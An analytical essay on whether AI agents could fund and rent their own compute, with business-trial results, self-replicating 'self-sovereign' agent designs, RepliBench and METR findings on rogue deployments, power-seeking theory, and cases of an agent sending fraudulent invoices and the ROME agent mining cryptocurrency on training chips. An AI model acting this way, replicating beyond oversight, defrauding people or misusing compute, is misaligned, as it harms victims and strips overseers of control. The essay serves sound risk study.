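An AI trying to pay for servers could sell digital work, which, unlike a café, needs no rent and hardly any stock. Two trials in 2026 tested this directly.

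Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven agents a computer, $300 in a bank account and a way to take card payments, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing from customers, though Grok 4.5 had paid itself $5. They had spent about $360, on top of the $2,800 it cost to run the models. Their main problem was that hardly anyone saw what they were selling. Between them they sent 2,797 emails but attracted only 11 genuine visitors. Almost all of the agents also chose to sleep for most of the time.

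Andon Labs ran a larger trial with newer models, and published the results on 5 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. They could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money:

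| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Fable's best sellers were energy reports for building permits and same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business still lost $503, the most of the 15, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

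These losses don't include the cost of running the models. Fable took in about $1.81 per business per hour and spent $4.44. Running the model might have added $5.60 per hour if it cost as much as in Bottleneck Labs' trial. Income would then have to rise more than fivefold to cover both costs.

Fable would have lost less money if it had been better at selling. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. At 4%, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly less than the $1,711 it spent. But Fable had only three days, and few human founders would have made a profit in that time either.

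People can build very successful businesses with AI agents. An investor quoted in The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) has seen companies make tens of millions within a year without raising venture capital. In one start-up with no employees, agents chose the disease, did the research and designed the trial for a drug that is now in animal testing. But the founder had already worked in the industry and decided that agents could rebuild what his old company did. AI work is clearly worth a lot of money, but agents have not yet shown that they can find a good opportunity and win customers without someone like him.

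### Freelance work

Freelancing might suit an agent better, because the customer has already decided what to buy. The Remote Labor Index, published in 2025, tests AI agents on real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including animation, game development and architectural design. In the first results, reviewers judged that a client would accept the best agent's work on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved a great deal since then.

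Qu and colleagues cite the index as evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. An agent could do this even with a very low success rate. If a project pays $600 and an agent succeeds once in 40 attempts, each attempt earns $15 on average, which could be more than it costs. But a freelancer who failed 39 out of 40 clients would soon stop getting work. The index estimates what the work would be worth, and nobody hires the agents. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests, which set one isolated task at a time, are very different from earning a living in an open market.

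### Agents that must pay for their own servers

Some developers have built agents that stop if they can't pay for their computing. Conway Research's *Automaton*, a free program from 2026, creates a cryptocurrency wallet when it first starts, then follows an initial instruction from its creator. It checks its balance as it works. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and when the balance reaches zero, it stops. If it does well, it can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a "child" with its own instructions.

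Conway Research calls its Automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence, but gives no figures for what any Automaton has earned. The program also has a command that lets its creator add money, so an Automaton that has been running for months may not have earned anything. EigenCloud's *Sovra* describes a media agent as earning cryptocurrency and paying for its own computing. The agent is built on EigenCloud's own technology, so the company's description is weak evidence that the agent makes a profit.

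To know whether an agent supports itself, we would need to separate its sales to strangers from everything else it receives. Starting capital, free servers and unpaid help come from its makers. Donations and gains on cryptocurrency can also make an agent rich even if nobody wants its work. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet, became a millionaire on paper after an investor gave it $50,000 in bitcoin and a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts rose in value. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies.

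A more ordinary example in their paper is an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, barely more than it costs to run a cheap model continuously. The figure comes from its developer's LinkedIn post.

### The case for self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without needing people to take part. They describe four levels of independence:

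| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Use tools, while a sponsor pays | The sponsor turns it off |
| 2 | Cover its own costs | Its hosting company shuts down its server |
| 3 | Start copies on other servers faster than people remove them | Platforms or markets change and its methods stop working |
| 4 | Change its own strategies and code to cope | No single company or authority can easily do it |

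Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary parts already exist. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, and some companies accept it as payment for servers and for the use of language models. Agents can already install software and start programs on a new machine. If an agent can start ten copies a week and people remove eight, the number of copies keeps growing. They therefore consider such agents a near-term possibility.

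Cloud companies could require proof of identity, and governments could hold developers liable. Qu and colleagues argue that these measures would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not prevent them, because some people would still release one as an experiment or out of malice. They compare such agents to early computer viruses and say that a few could be enough to cause serious harm.

Level 2 is the weakest part of the argument. None of the 22 agents or businesses in the two online trials came close to covering its costs. Automaton's design already includes replication and self-modification, which belong to Levels 3 and 4, but copying an agent that loses money only makes the losses grow faster.

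Crime is another possible source of income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may find that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended this. Bottleneck Labs saw a mild case within three days. When email companies blocked its messages, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices before anyone paid. An agent that commits fraud doesn't need to offer anything people want, but fraud also leads victims, banks and the police to act against it. Conway Research's rules for Automaton forbid spam and fraud, and require it to accept being shut down rather than harm anyone.

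Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a commentary on AI policy, expects that agents will eventually pay their own computing bills. This seems plausible, since a fivefold gap between income and cost is not large when models improve every few months and the price of a given capability keeps falling. But other sellers would get the better and cheaper models too, so the prices an agent could charge for its work would probably fall along with its costs. An agent is most likely to earn enough to grow quickly just after it becomes good enough to replace people in some kind of work, before many others can do the same.

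## How much would rented servers add to an AI's capability?

An AI with money could rent chips to run more copies of itself, think for longer about each problem, or train a better successor. Cloud companies often charge by the hour, so in principle the same budget can rent a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time. An AI that spent everything on one short burst would briefly have far more computing power than if it spread the spending over a longer period.

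### What $100,000 rents

At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $100,000 buys 40,000 chip-hours. That is 4.6 chips for a year or about 1,670 chips for a day. The burst provides 365 times as many chips for 1/365 of the time, so the total calculation is the same either way. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its peak, the total is

40,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

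This is under a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and Grok 4's run was about five times larger than that.

Chips have also become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by a firm that tracks the chip market, put the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Customers without a long contract pay more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that price, $100,000 buys little more than half as much:

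| | At $2.50 an hour | At $4.50 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 40,000 | 22,200 |
| Chips for a year | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Chips for a day | 1,670 | 930 |
| Training compute | 5.8 × 10²² FLOP | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Budgets of this size needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run | 1,700 | 3,100 |

After the burst, the AI has no chips and no money. It gains from the burst only if it faces a deadline or if the work leaves something useful behind, such as a discovery or a trained model. The HAWK attack, which also cost about $100,000, is an example of a lasting result.

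### More copies or longer thinking

An AI that pays for access to a model can start extra copies without renting chips itself. Each agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial cost $5.60 an hour. At that rate, $100,000 pays for about 17,900 hours of work, enough to run two agents for a year or 740 for a day.

Suppose that one agent would need ten days to finish a project, and that a tenth of the work has to happen one step at a time:

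| Agents | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 days | $1,300 |
| 10 | 1.9 days | $2,600 |
| 740 | 1 day | $100,000 |

Going from one agent to ten makes the project about five times faster at twice the cost. The next 730 agents cost another $97,000 and save less than a day. A burst of rented servers works much better for a job with thousands of independent parts, such as checking thousands of programs for security flaws.

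Longer thinking can also improve results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents could solve harder tasks when it let them use more compute in its tests. But because an agent writes its tokens one at a time, renting more chips can't fit a year of its thinking into a day.

A fixed budget has been buying more AI work each year, even though chip rents rose in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, a budget that pays for two agents today would pay for 18 equally capable ones next year.

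### Training a successor

A budget of $100,000 falls furthest short for training a model. By the Chinchilla rule, the best use of 6 × 10²² FLOP is a model with about 22 billion parameters, trained on about 440 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.04, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla in 2022. Newer methods and data would produce a much better model than this formula suggests, but companies with thousands of times more compute have them too.

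To match a 10²⁶ FLOP run with this budget, the AI would need methods 1,700 times more efficient than those used for that run. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, such methods would exist in a little over three years. If it only triples each year, they would take almost seven. The leading models would have improved by then. Some of the most valuable improvements also help large runs more than small ones, so the AI would probably benefit less from them than the large companies would.

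Adapting an existing model costs less than training one from scratch, but can still be expensive. The reinforcement learning run that Khatri and colleagues used to test their scaling curve took 100,000 chip-hours, which would cost $250,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Smaller adaptations might cost only a few thousand dollars. They could make a model better at one kind of work, but there is little reason to expect each one to make it much more intelligent.

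### A rented chip has no model on it

An AI needs its own weights (its parameters) to run a copy of itself on rented chips. The leading companies do not publish the weights of their best models, and a model does not normally have access to the weights it runs on. A Claude agent with a bank account could therefore rent a server but could not put Claude on it. It would have to buy access to Claude like any other customer, and Anthropic could cut off that access.

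Anyone can download open-weight models, but they are somewhat weaker than the best closed models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, was about six or seven months behind the best closed models.

Large models also need a lot of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 of them. In practice this means renting two servers with eight chips each, which costs $40 an hour if each chip costs $2.50. One agent would leave most of that capacity unused. Renting the servers would be cheaper than paying $5.60 an hour for each agent only if at least eight agents shared them.

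### Why scattered chips are a poor substitute for a data centre

An AI might try to rent its 1,670 chips from many providers. This would make training much harder, because the machines have to exchange large amounts of data. In the usual method, each machine works on different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The machines then average their changes before the next step begins.

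For the 22-billion-parameter model, each exchange involves about 44 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. If each step covers 2 million tokens, the whole run takes about 220,000 steps, and 1,670 H100s can calculate each one in 0.4 seconds. A server built for training can send 44 gigabytes in about a tenth of a second. Sending the same data over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second takes almost six minutes. At that speed, a run that would take one day in a single data centre would take about two and a half years, with the chips idle nearly all the time.

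Researchers have found ways for machines to communicate less during training. In 2023 a DeepMind team tested a method in which groups of machines train separately for about 500 steps before they combine their results. That would reduce the exchanges in this example from 220,000 to 440, and the run would take about three days. But the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the final model tends to be worse when there are more groups. Each group must also have enough memory to train the whole model, which rules out small sites for the largest models.

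Running copies of a trained model is much easier to spread across servers than training is. Copies on different servers can work independently and send each other short messages. Even a model too large for one server can run on two, because the servers only need to pass tens of kilobytes between them for each token. Scattered chips can therefore run many agents more easily than they can produce a better model.

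### Can anyone rent 1,670 chips for a day?

The burst also depends on someone having chips to spare. In early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip SemiAnalysis tracked. When it asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

The shortage continued into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen by 35% since January and H200 rents by 160%. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month per eight-chip H100 server (roughly $2.50 per chip-hour) for a three-month rental but found no supplier. The highest listed price in the Yangtze River Delta was 87,000 yuan.

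SemiAnalysis finds that customers usually sign contracts for at least six months, and that AI companies sign for four or five years to get clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 or more of Nvidia's newest chips. Long contracts remove the advantage of renting many chips for a short time. If the shortest available contract is six months, $100,000 rents nine H100s at $2.50 an hour, instead of 1,670 for a day. Even 64 H100s for six months would cost about $700,000.

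Shortages can end. Before late 2025, providers had plenty of spare chips and competed on price, and most observers expected rental prices to keep falling. In another glut, an AI might be able to rent a large cluster for a few days.

Buying access to a model also differs from renting chips, because the AI companies have already signed the long contracts for the chips and sell the model's output by the token. Within the companies' usage limits, an AI could still buy a burst of extra copies or longer thinking, but it could not use this access to pretrain a successor.

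### How well can agents get hold of computing power?

AISI tests some of the necessary skills with a benchmark called RepliBench, which it published in 2025. The tasks cover getting a model's weights, getting compute, copying the model onto that compute, and keeping it running there. They include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud company.

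AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and compute and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world, because the tasks are simplified and an AI would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four 13% of the time. With a 90% chance at each stage, it would pass all four 66% of the time, so a moderate improvement on each task could greatly increase the chance of completing them all.

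METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside the companies that build them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

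Unlike a paying customer, a rogue deployment inside an AI company wouldn't have to earn money or rent anything, because the chips and weights are already there. The evidence is limited because the companies could redact private information and could have left the project without public notice. METR also did not estimate how many copies such a deployment could run.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

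Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and governments have considered similar rules for cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers do the same for their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was mainly a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers, not to AI agents that act as customers.

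The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement, although the identity checks rest on a separate order from 2021. Without a final rule, cloud companies largely decide how much to ask customers beyond what sanctions and export controls require. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates the companies that develop, supply and use AI systems, and it has no general requirement for cloud companies to identify their customers.

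Identity checks require a person or a company to take responsibility for the account, though they can't detect whether the customer is an AI. That requirement would be an obstacle for an AI acting alone, but much less of one if its owner had agreed to rent servers for it. Large orders bring more scrutiny in either case. Providers negotiate big contracts individually, and some now receive more than 20% of the price in advance.

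Rules on chips can also be hard to enforce. Epoch AI compared the trade records of China and Malaysia for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled despite American export controls.

### Could such an AI rival a large company?

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an enormous number of AI copies could run at once. He supposes that someone trains an AI able to do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training takes far more compute than running the finished model. Using estimates from Cotra's report, Karnofsky calculates that the compute used for training could run several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age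 population, for a year. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, until there were billions of them.

The number of copies is much smaller with today's models. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 could then run about 1.6 million copies for a year. The numbers differ mainly because Cotra's report assumed that human-level AI would take thousands of times more training compute.

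Even 1.6 million skilled workers would be a powerful workforce, but whoever controlled the training cluster would control them. An AI with $100,000 would start with the equivalent of two workers. The argument for enormous scale is therefore much stronger for an AI that can already use a large company's chips than for one that has to rent its first server.

In a rogue-replication version of the scenario *AI 2027*, self-replicating AIs appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open model, and grow to about 100,000 by November. About 70% of them try to earn income. These figures come from a story about a possible future, not from measurements. Running 100,000 copies for a year would cost $876 million at $1 an hour per copy, the rate for a cheap model, or $4.9 billion at $5.60 an hour.

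Even if agents became profitable, they would be trying to catch up with companies that were also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Suppose an AI started with 4.6 chips and doubled its stock every 83 days, as an agent earning $7 an hour could in the previous section's example. It would take almost eight years to catch up with a company that started with 1.7 million chips and quadrupled its stock each year. Neither could grow that fast for so long, because there wouldn't be enough chips.

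However, Epoch AI points out that the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute, and that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so there is a large pool of chips that other customers can use. In January 2026, the world had 15 million H100 equivalents. An AI that rented 1% of them would have 150,000, more than the roughly 100,000 in the largest known AI data centre in September 2024. At $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $3.3 billion a year. A very successful business could afford this, but it would have to outbid customers who sign for years at a time.

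An AI that rented 150,000 chips would also be hard to overlook. Suppliers would want to know how it planned to pay, and competitors and governments would want to know what it was doing. A few dozen chips would attract much less attention, so an AI could far more plausibly keep a small operation going than secretly build a large one.

An AI using rented servers would improve its position relative to the large companies if governments made those companies slow down while it kept growing. But governments able to enforce that could probably restrict large rentals too. Small rentals would be harder to control because so many ordinary businesses rent a few chips.

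## Would an AI seek more compute, and does its motivation decide the danger?

An AI that made a profit would still have to choose what to spend it on. The agent earning $7 an hour in the earlier example doubled its copies every 83 days because it spent all its profit on new ones. If it spent only a share s of the profit this way, the number of copies would grow at the rate

g = s × (r − c) ÷ F

With s at one half, the copies would double every 166 days. With s at zero, there would only ever be one.

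An AI's motivation therefore helps determine whether its computing power grows and, separately, what it does with its abilities. One AI might keep acquiring chips to study malaria, while another might have no interest in chips but help a criminal who asked it to.

Chips alone don't give an AI either kind of motive. AIXI needed a reward from outside, and Automaton starts with an instruction from its creator. People who expect an AI to seek compute without being told to usually argue that compute would help with almost any other goal it might have.

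### Resources as a means to other ends

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against changes, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". An AI with a harmless goal could therefore still behave in harmful ways.

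In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separates two ideas in this argument. The first, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent seeks for its own sake. A superintelligent AI could care only about calculating the digits of pi. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. This skill can serve any goal, so having more of it doesn't make an agent kinder or crueller. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which goals are likely or how hard it would be to give an AI a particular one.

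Bostrom's other idea, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of such things is similar to Omohundro's and includes resources. An AI could use extra compute to run faster or for longer, or to work out better ways of using what it already has.

Even a modest goal can create a use for more compute. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the count is wrong, and each check divides that chance by ten. If a correct count is worth $1,000 to the AI, the first check is worth $90, the second $9 and the third 90 cents. If computing power is free, the AI has a reason to keep checking, but if each check costs $10, it should stop after one.

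The difficulty of getting more compute therefore matters a great deal. Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition applies to a single superintelligence with no serious rivals and very easy ways of getting more resources, such as space probes that copy themselves. He accepts that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar power, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. An AI that has to rent chips in a sold-out market lacks that technology and also has such competitors.

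### Intelligence without ambition

Some researchers think these fears project human nature onto machines. People often want status and control over others, probably because these desires helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. An AI has no such ancestors, so it could become more intelligent without wanting to dominate. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker in connection with this view.

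Bostrom agrees that an artificial mind need not care about rivals or reputation. He objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. Most do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. An AI could acquire compute for a similar reason, without any ambition.

An AI with no wish to dominate could still have a reason to seek power as a means to its other goals. The motive still matters, because an agent that wants power for its own sake may never have enough, while one that wants it as a means has a reason to stop when the downsides of getting more outweigh the benefits.

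### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Turner and colleagues studied whether power-seeking follows from the structure of an agent's choices, without assuming human-like instincts. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

In their main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down. Here is a simplified version. Going left leads to one place where the agent can stay, and going right leads to a choice of two. Shutting down leads to a single state that it can never leave. The agent cares only about its long-run reward, so it heads for the place with the highest reward and stays there. Now assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places in every possible order:

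| First move | Number of orders in which it is best |
| --- | --- |
| Shut down | 6 |
| Left | 6 |
| Right | 12 |

The agent avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders, although it gets no special reward for surviving. If it had 99 places to choose from while running, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the orders. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of long-run outcomes, compared with one for a player who dies immediately.

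The proof works by swapping rewards. If going left is best, swapping the reward on the left with one of the two on the right makes going right best. This pairs every order of the rewards that favours left with one that favours right. Some orders favour right both before and after the swap, so more orders favour right than left.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

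power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state, V(s) is the largest total reward it can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as one now. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward is there. Either place on the right has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

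The theorems cover only optimal policies, which always choose the best available action, and trained AI systems rarely do that. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later extended the results to any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes (their value to the agent, weighted by probability), and to agents that make decisions in many other ways.

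Chips and money appear in neither the small example nor the main theorems. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Counting sheep

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that we can learn little about real agents by counting reward functions. He imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, in which the agent does something harmless such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave.

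In the simplified example, the best reward would be in one of the 97 sheep-counting states in 97% of the orders, and in one of the three places outside in the other 3%. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. If this is right, designers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. If instead the agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, but then we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state either.

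Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on a reshuffled version of them. A person could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, and most ways of reshuffling that person's values would favour one of the crimes. This doesn't mean that people who help old ladies are lucky not to be criminals, because their upbringing made some values much more likely than others. Similarly, training could make an AI far more likely to accept shutdown than we would expect from counting reshuffled values.

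Turner and colleagues partly accept this point, noting that the reward isn't arbitrary because developers usually try to specify a good one. But they think it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't model training, so they can't be used to determine how often developers succeed.

### Random desires and Russian roulette

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants more of Bostrom's argument to test it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he supposes that a superintelligent AI has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single choice between two actions, such an AI is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would bring it more resources, because randomly drawn desires don't favor any particular outcome. For example, an AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way to gather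 resources or improve its own mind.

Gallow does find three biases. The AI tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that allow more choices later on. As an example of the third bias, suppose the AI is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. It should take the first prize only if it likes that one best, so with random desires it waits on the first day 90% of the time.

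Keeping choices open is different from staying alive or gathering resources, so this supports power-seeking less than it seems to. Suppose an AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires will usually play, because playing can lead to more choices.

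Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and might fail. An AI could decide against buying more compute for similar reasons. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's idea contains "some grains of truth" but doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default.

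### When more compute helps with every goal

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, defends part of the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The paper replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney measures an agent's power by how much it can change the probabilities of different outcomes.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An AI with little compute can choose any one of them and give it a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. With more compute, it can raise that chance to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. More compute is therefore better for the AI whichever outcome it prefers. Tarsney proves that any agent maximising expected utility will choose a position that expands its options in every direction like this, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

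Such an agent would also take a risk to get the extra compute. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the extra compute raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. It would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with a utility of 0, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

Tarsney names money, energy and compute as resources that might work this way. He admits this is an idealisation, because real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, an AI that spends a month earning money for chips can't spend that month on its task.

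When there are trade-offs, which position gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. In one of Tarsney's examples, applied to four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the rest, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of each choice for two agents:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
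| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please (likes three of the four) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (likes only one) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agents make opposite choices, and nobody could predict either without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of situations by power has this problem.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it liked. Most goals would then make power attractive, unless the agent already had very good prospects or trying to gain power had very serious downsides. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents. His argument therefore applies better to an AI that could take control of a large company's chips than to one that has not yet rented a server.

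An AI can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings, but who would each give way if anyone suggested something else. Each has complete power over the pizza, and no one loses by it. Compute is harder to share, since two customers can't both use all of a chip at the same time. An AI could rent a few spare chips with hardly any effect on anyone else, but to get most of the world's supply, it would have to take chips from other users.

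### How strongly would it want more?

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing by every possible means. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Anyone arguing that power-seeking leads to catastrophe would have to show that many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with countries, which seek power but don't usually try to wipe out every competitor. A country may care at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

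A little concern for others may not be enough to restrain an AI whose abilities keep growing. Suppose it treats the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 100 units. It will leave people alone if it could gain only 5 units by taking over, but not if it could gain 500. Thorstad calls this possibility "rapid swamping". He accepts that such an AI would be dangerous, but sees little reason to expect developers to build one.

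Training can produce unintended goals. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means of opening chests. An AI could likewise learn to pursue money or compute for its own sake if it often needed more of them during training.

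Thorstad doubts that a language model would make such a crude mistake, because it understands what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with the explanation that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

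This is good evidence that the model correctly interpreted the limits of the instruction, but weaker evidence about how an agent would behave in a long task with tools and a score to raise. An agent can correctly identify what its user would want and still do something else if training has rewarded that.

### A person can supply the motive

An AI can be dangerous without a dangerous goal of its own if its user has one. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for example, the researchers chose the target. An AI that always obeyed its user would have no ambition of its own, but it would be more useful to a criminal than one that sometimes refused.

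The same is true of gathering resources. A person who wants more money can tell an agent to earn it, rent servers and reinvest the profit. That person would then supply the motive to gather resources, which Omohundro and Bostrom derive from the agent's other goals.

If the orthogonality thesis is right and intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve a criminal's, and making an AI more capable won't by itself make it refuse. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. The danger depends less on an AI's motives when other people can change them.

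### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The arguments so far are mostly about imagined agents, but a real one, ROME, used computing power for a purpose its developers had not given it. ROME is an open-source AI agent based on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and *Let It Flow* (2025) describes its training.

During reinforcement learning, the AI agent ROME worked on tasks in isolated computer environments. It diverted some of the chips to cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing calculations. Mining was neither part of its tasks nor needed to complete them. The developers at first suspected an ordinary security breach, but the suspicious network traffic occurred when the agent was using tools and running code.

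One explanation is that ROME was pursuing an instrumental goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. Money can help with many tasks, and mining turns computing power into money. But mining takes compute that the agent could have used for its task. The coins would have helped only if the agent could spend them before the attempt ended, or if it was following a plan that continued across attempts.

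Alternatively, the agent may have been trying out commands without any lasting aim. Language models learn from huge amounts of text about servers, some of which describes mining. Reinforcement learning encourages a model to try different actions, and it can make an irrelevant one more likely if it happens to occur in a successful attempt. The developers similarly describe the behaviour as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning.

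A person could also have been responsible indirectly. Attackers often use other people's servers for mining, and an agent might run harmful code that it found in a file or a downloaded program. The traffic matched the agent's actions, which shows that the agent was involved but doesn't rule out an attacker. If ROME had controlled the wallet and later spent the coins on more computing, the first explanation would be much stronger.

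ROME completed 24.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work with command-line tools, so it was not an exceptionally capable model. An agent can therefore start misusing the chips it has access to without having been trained on record amounts of compute.

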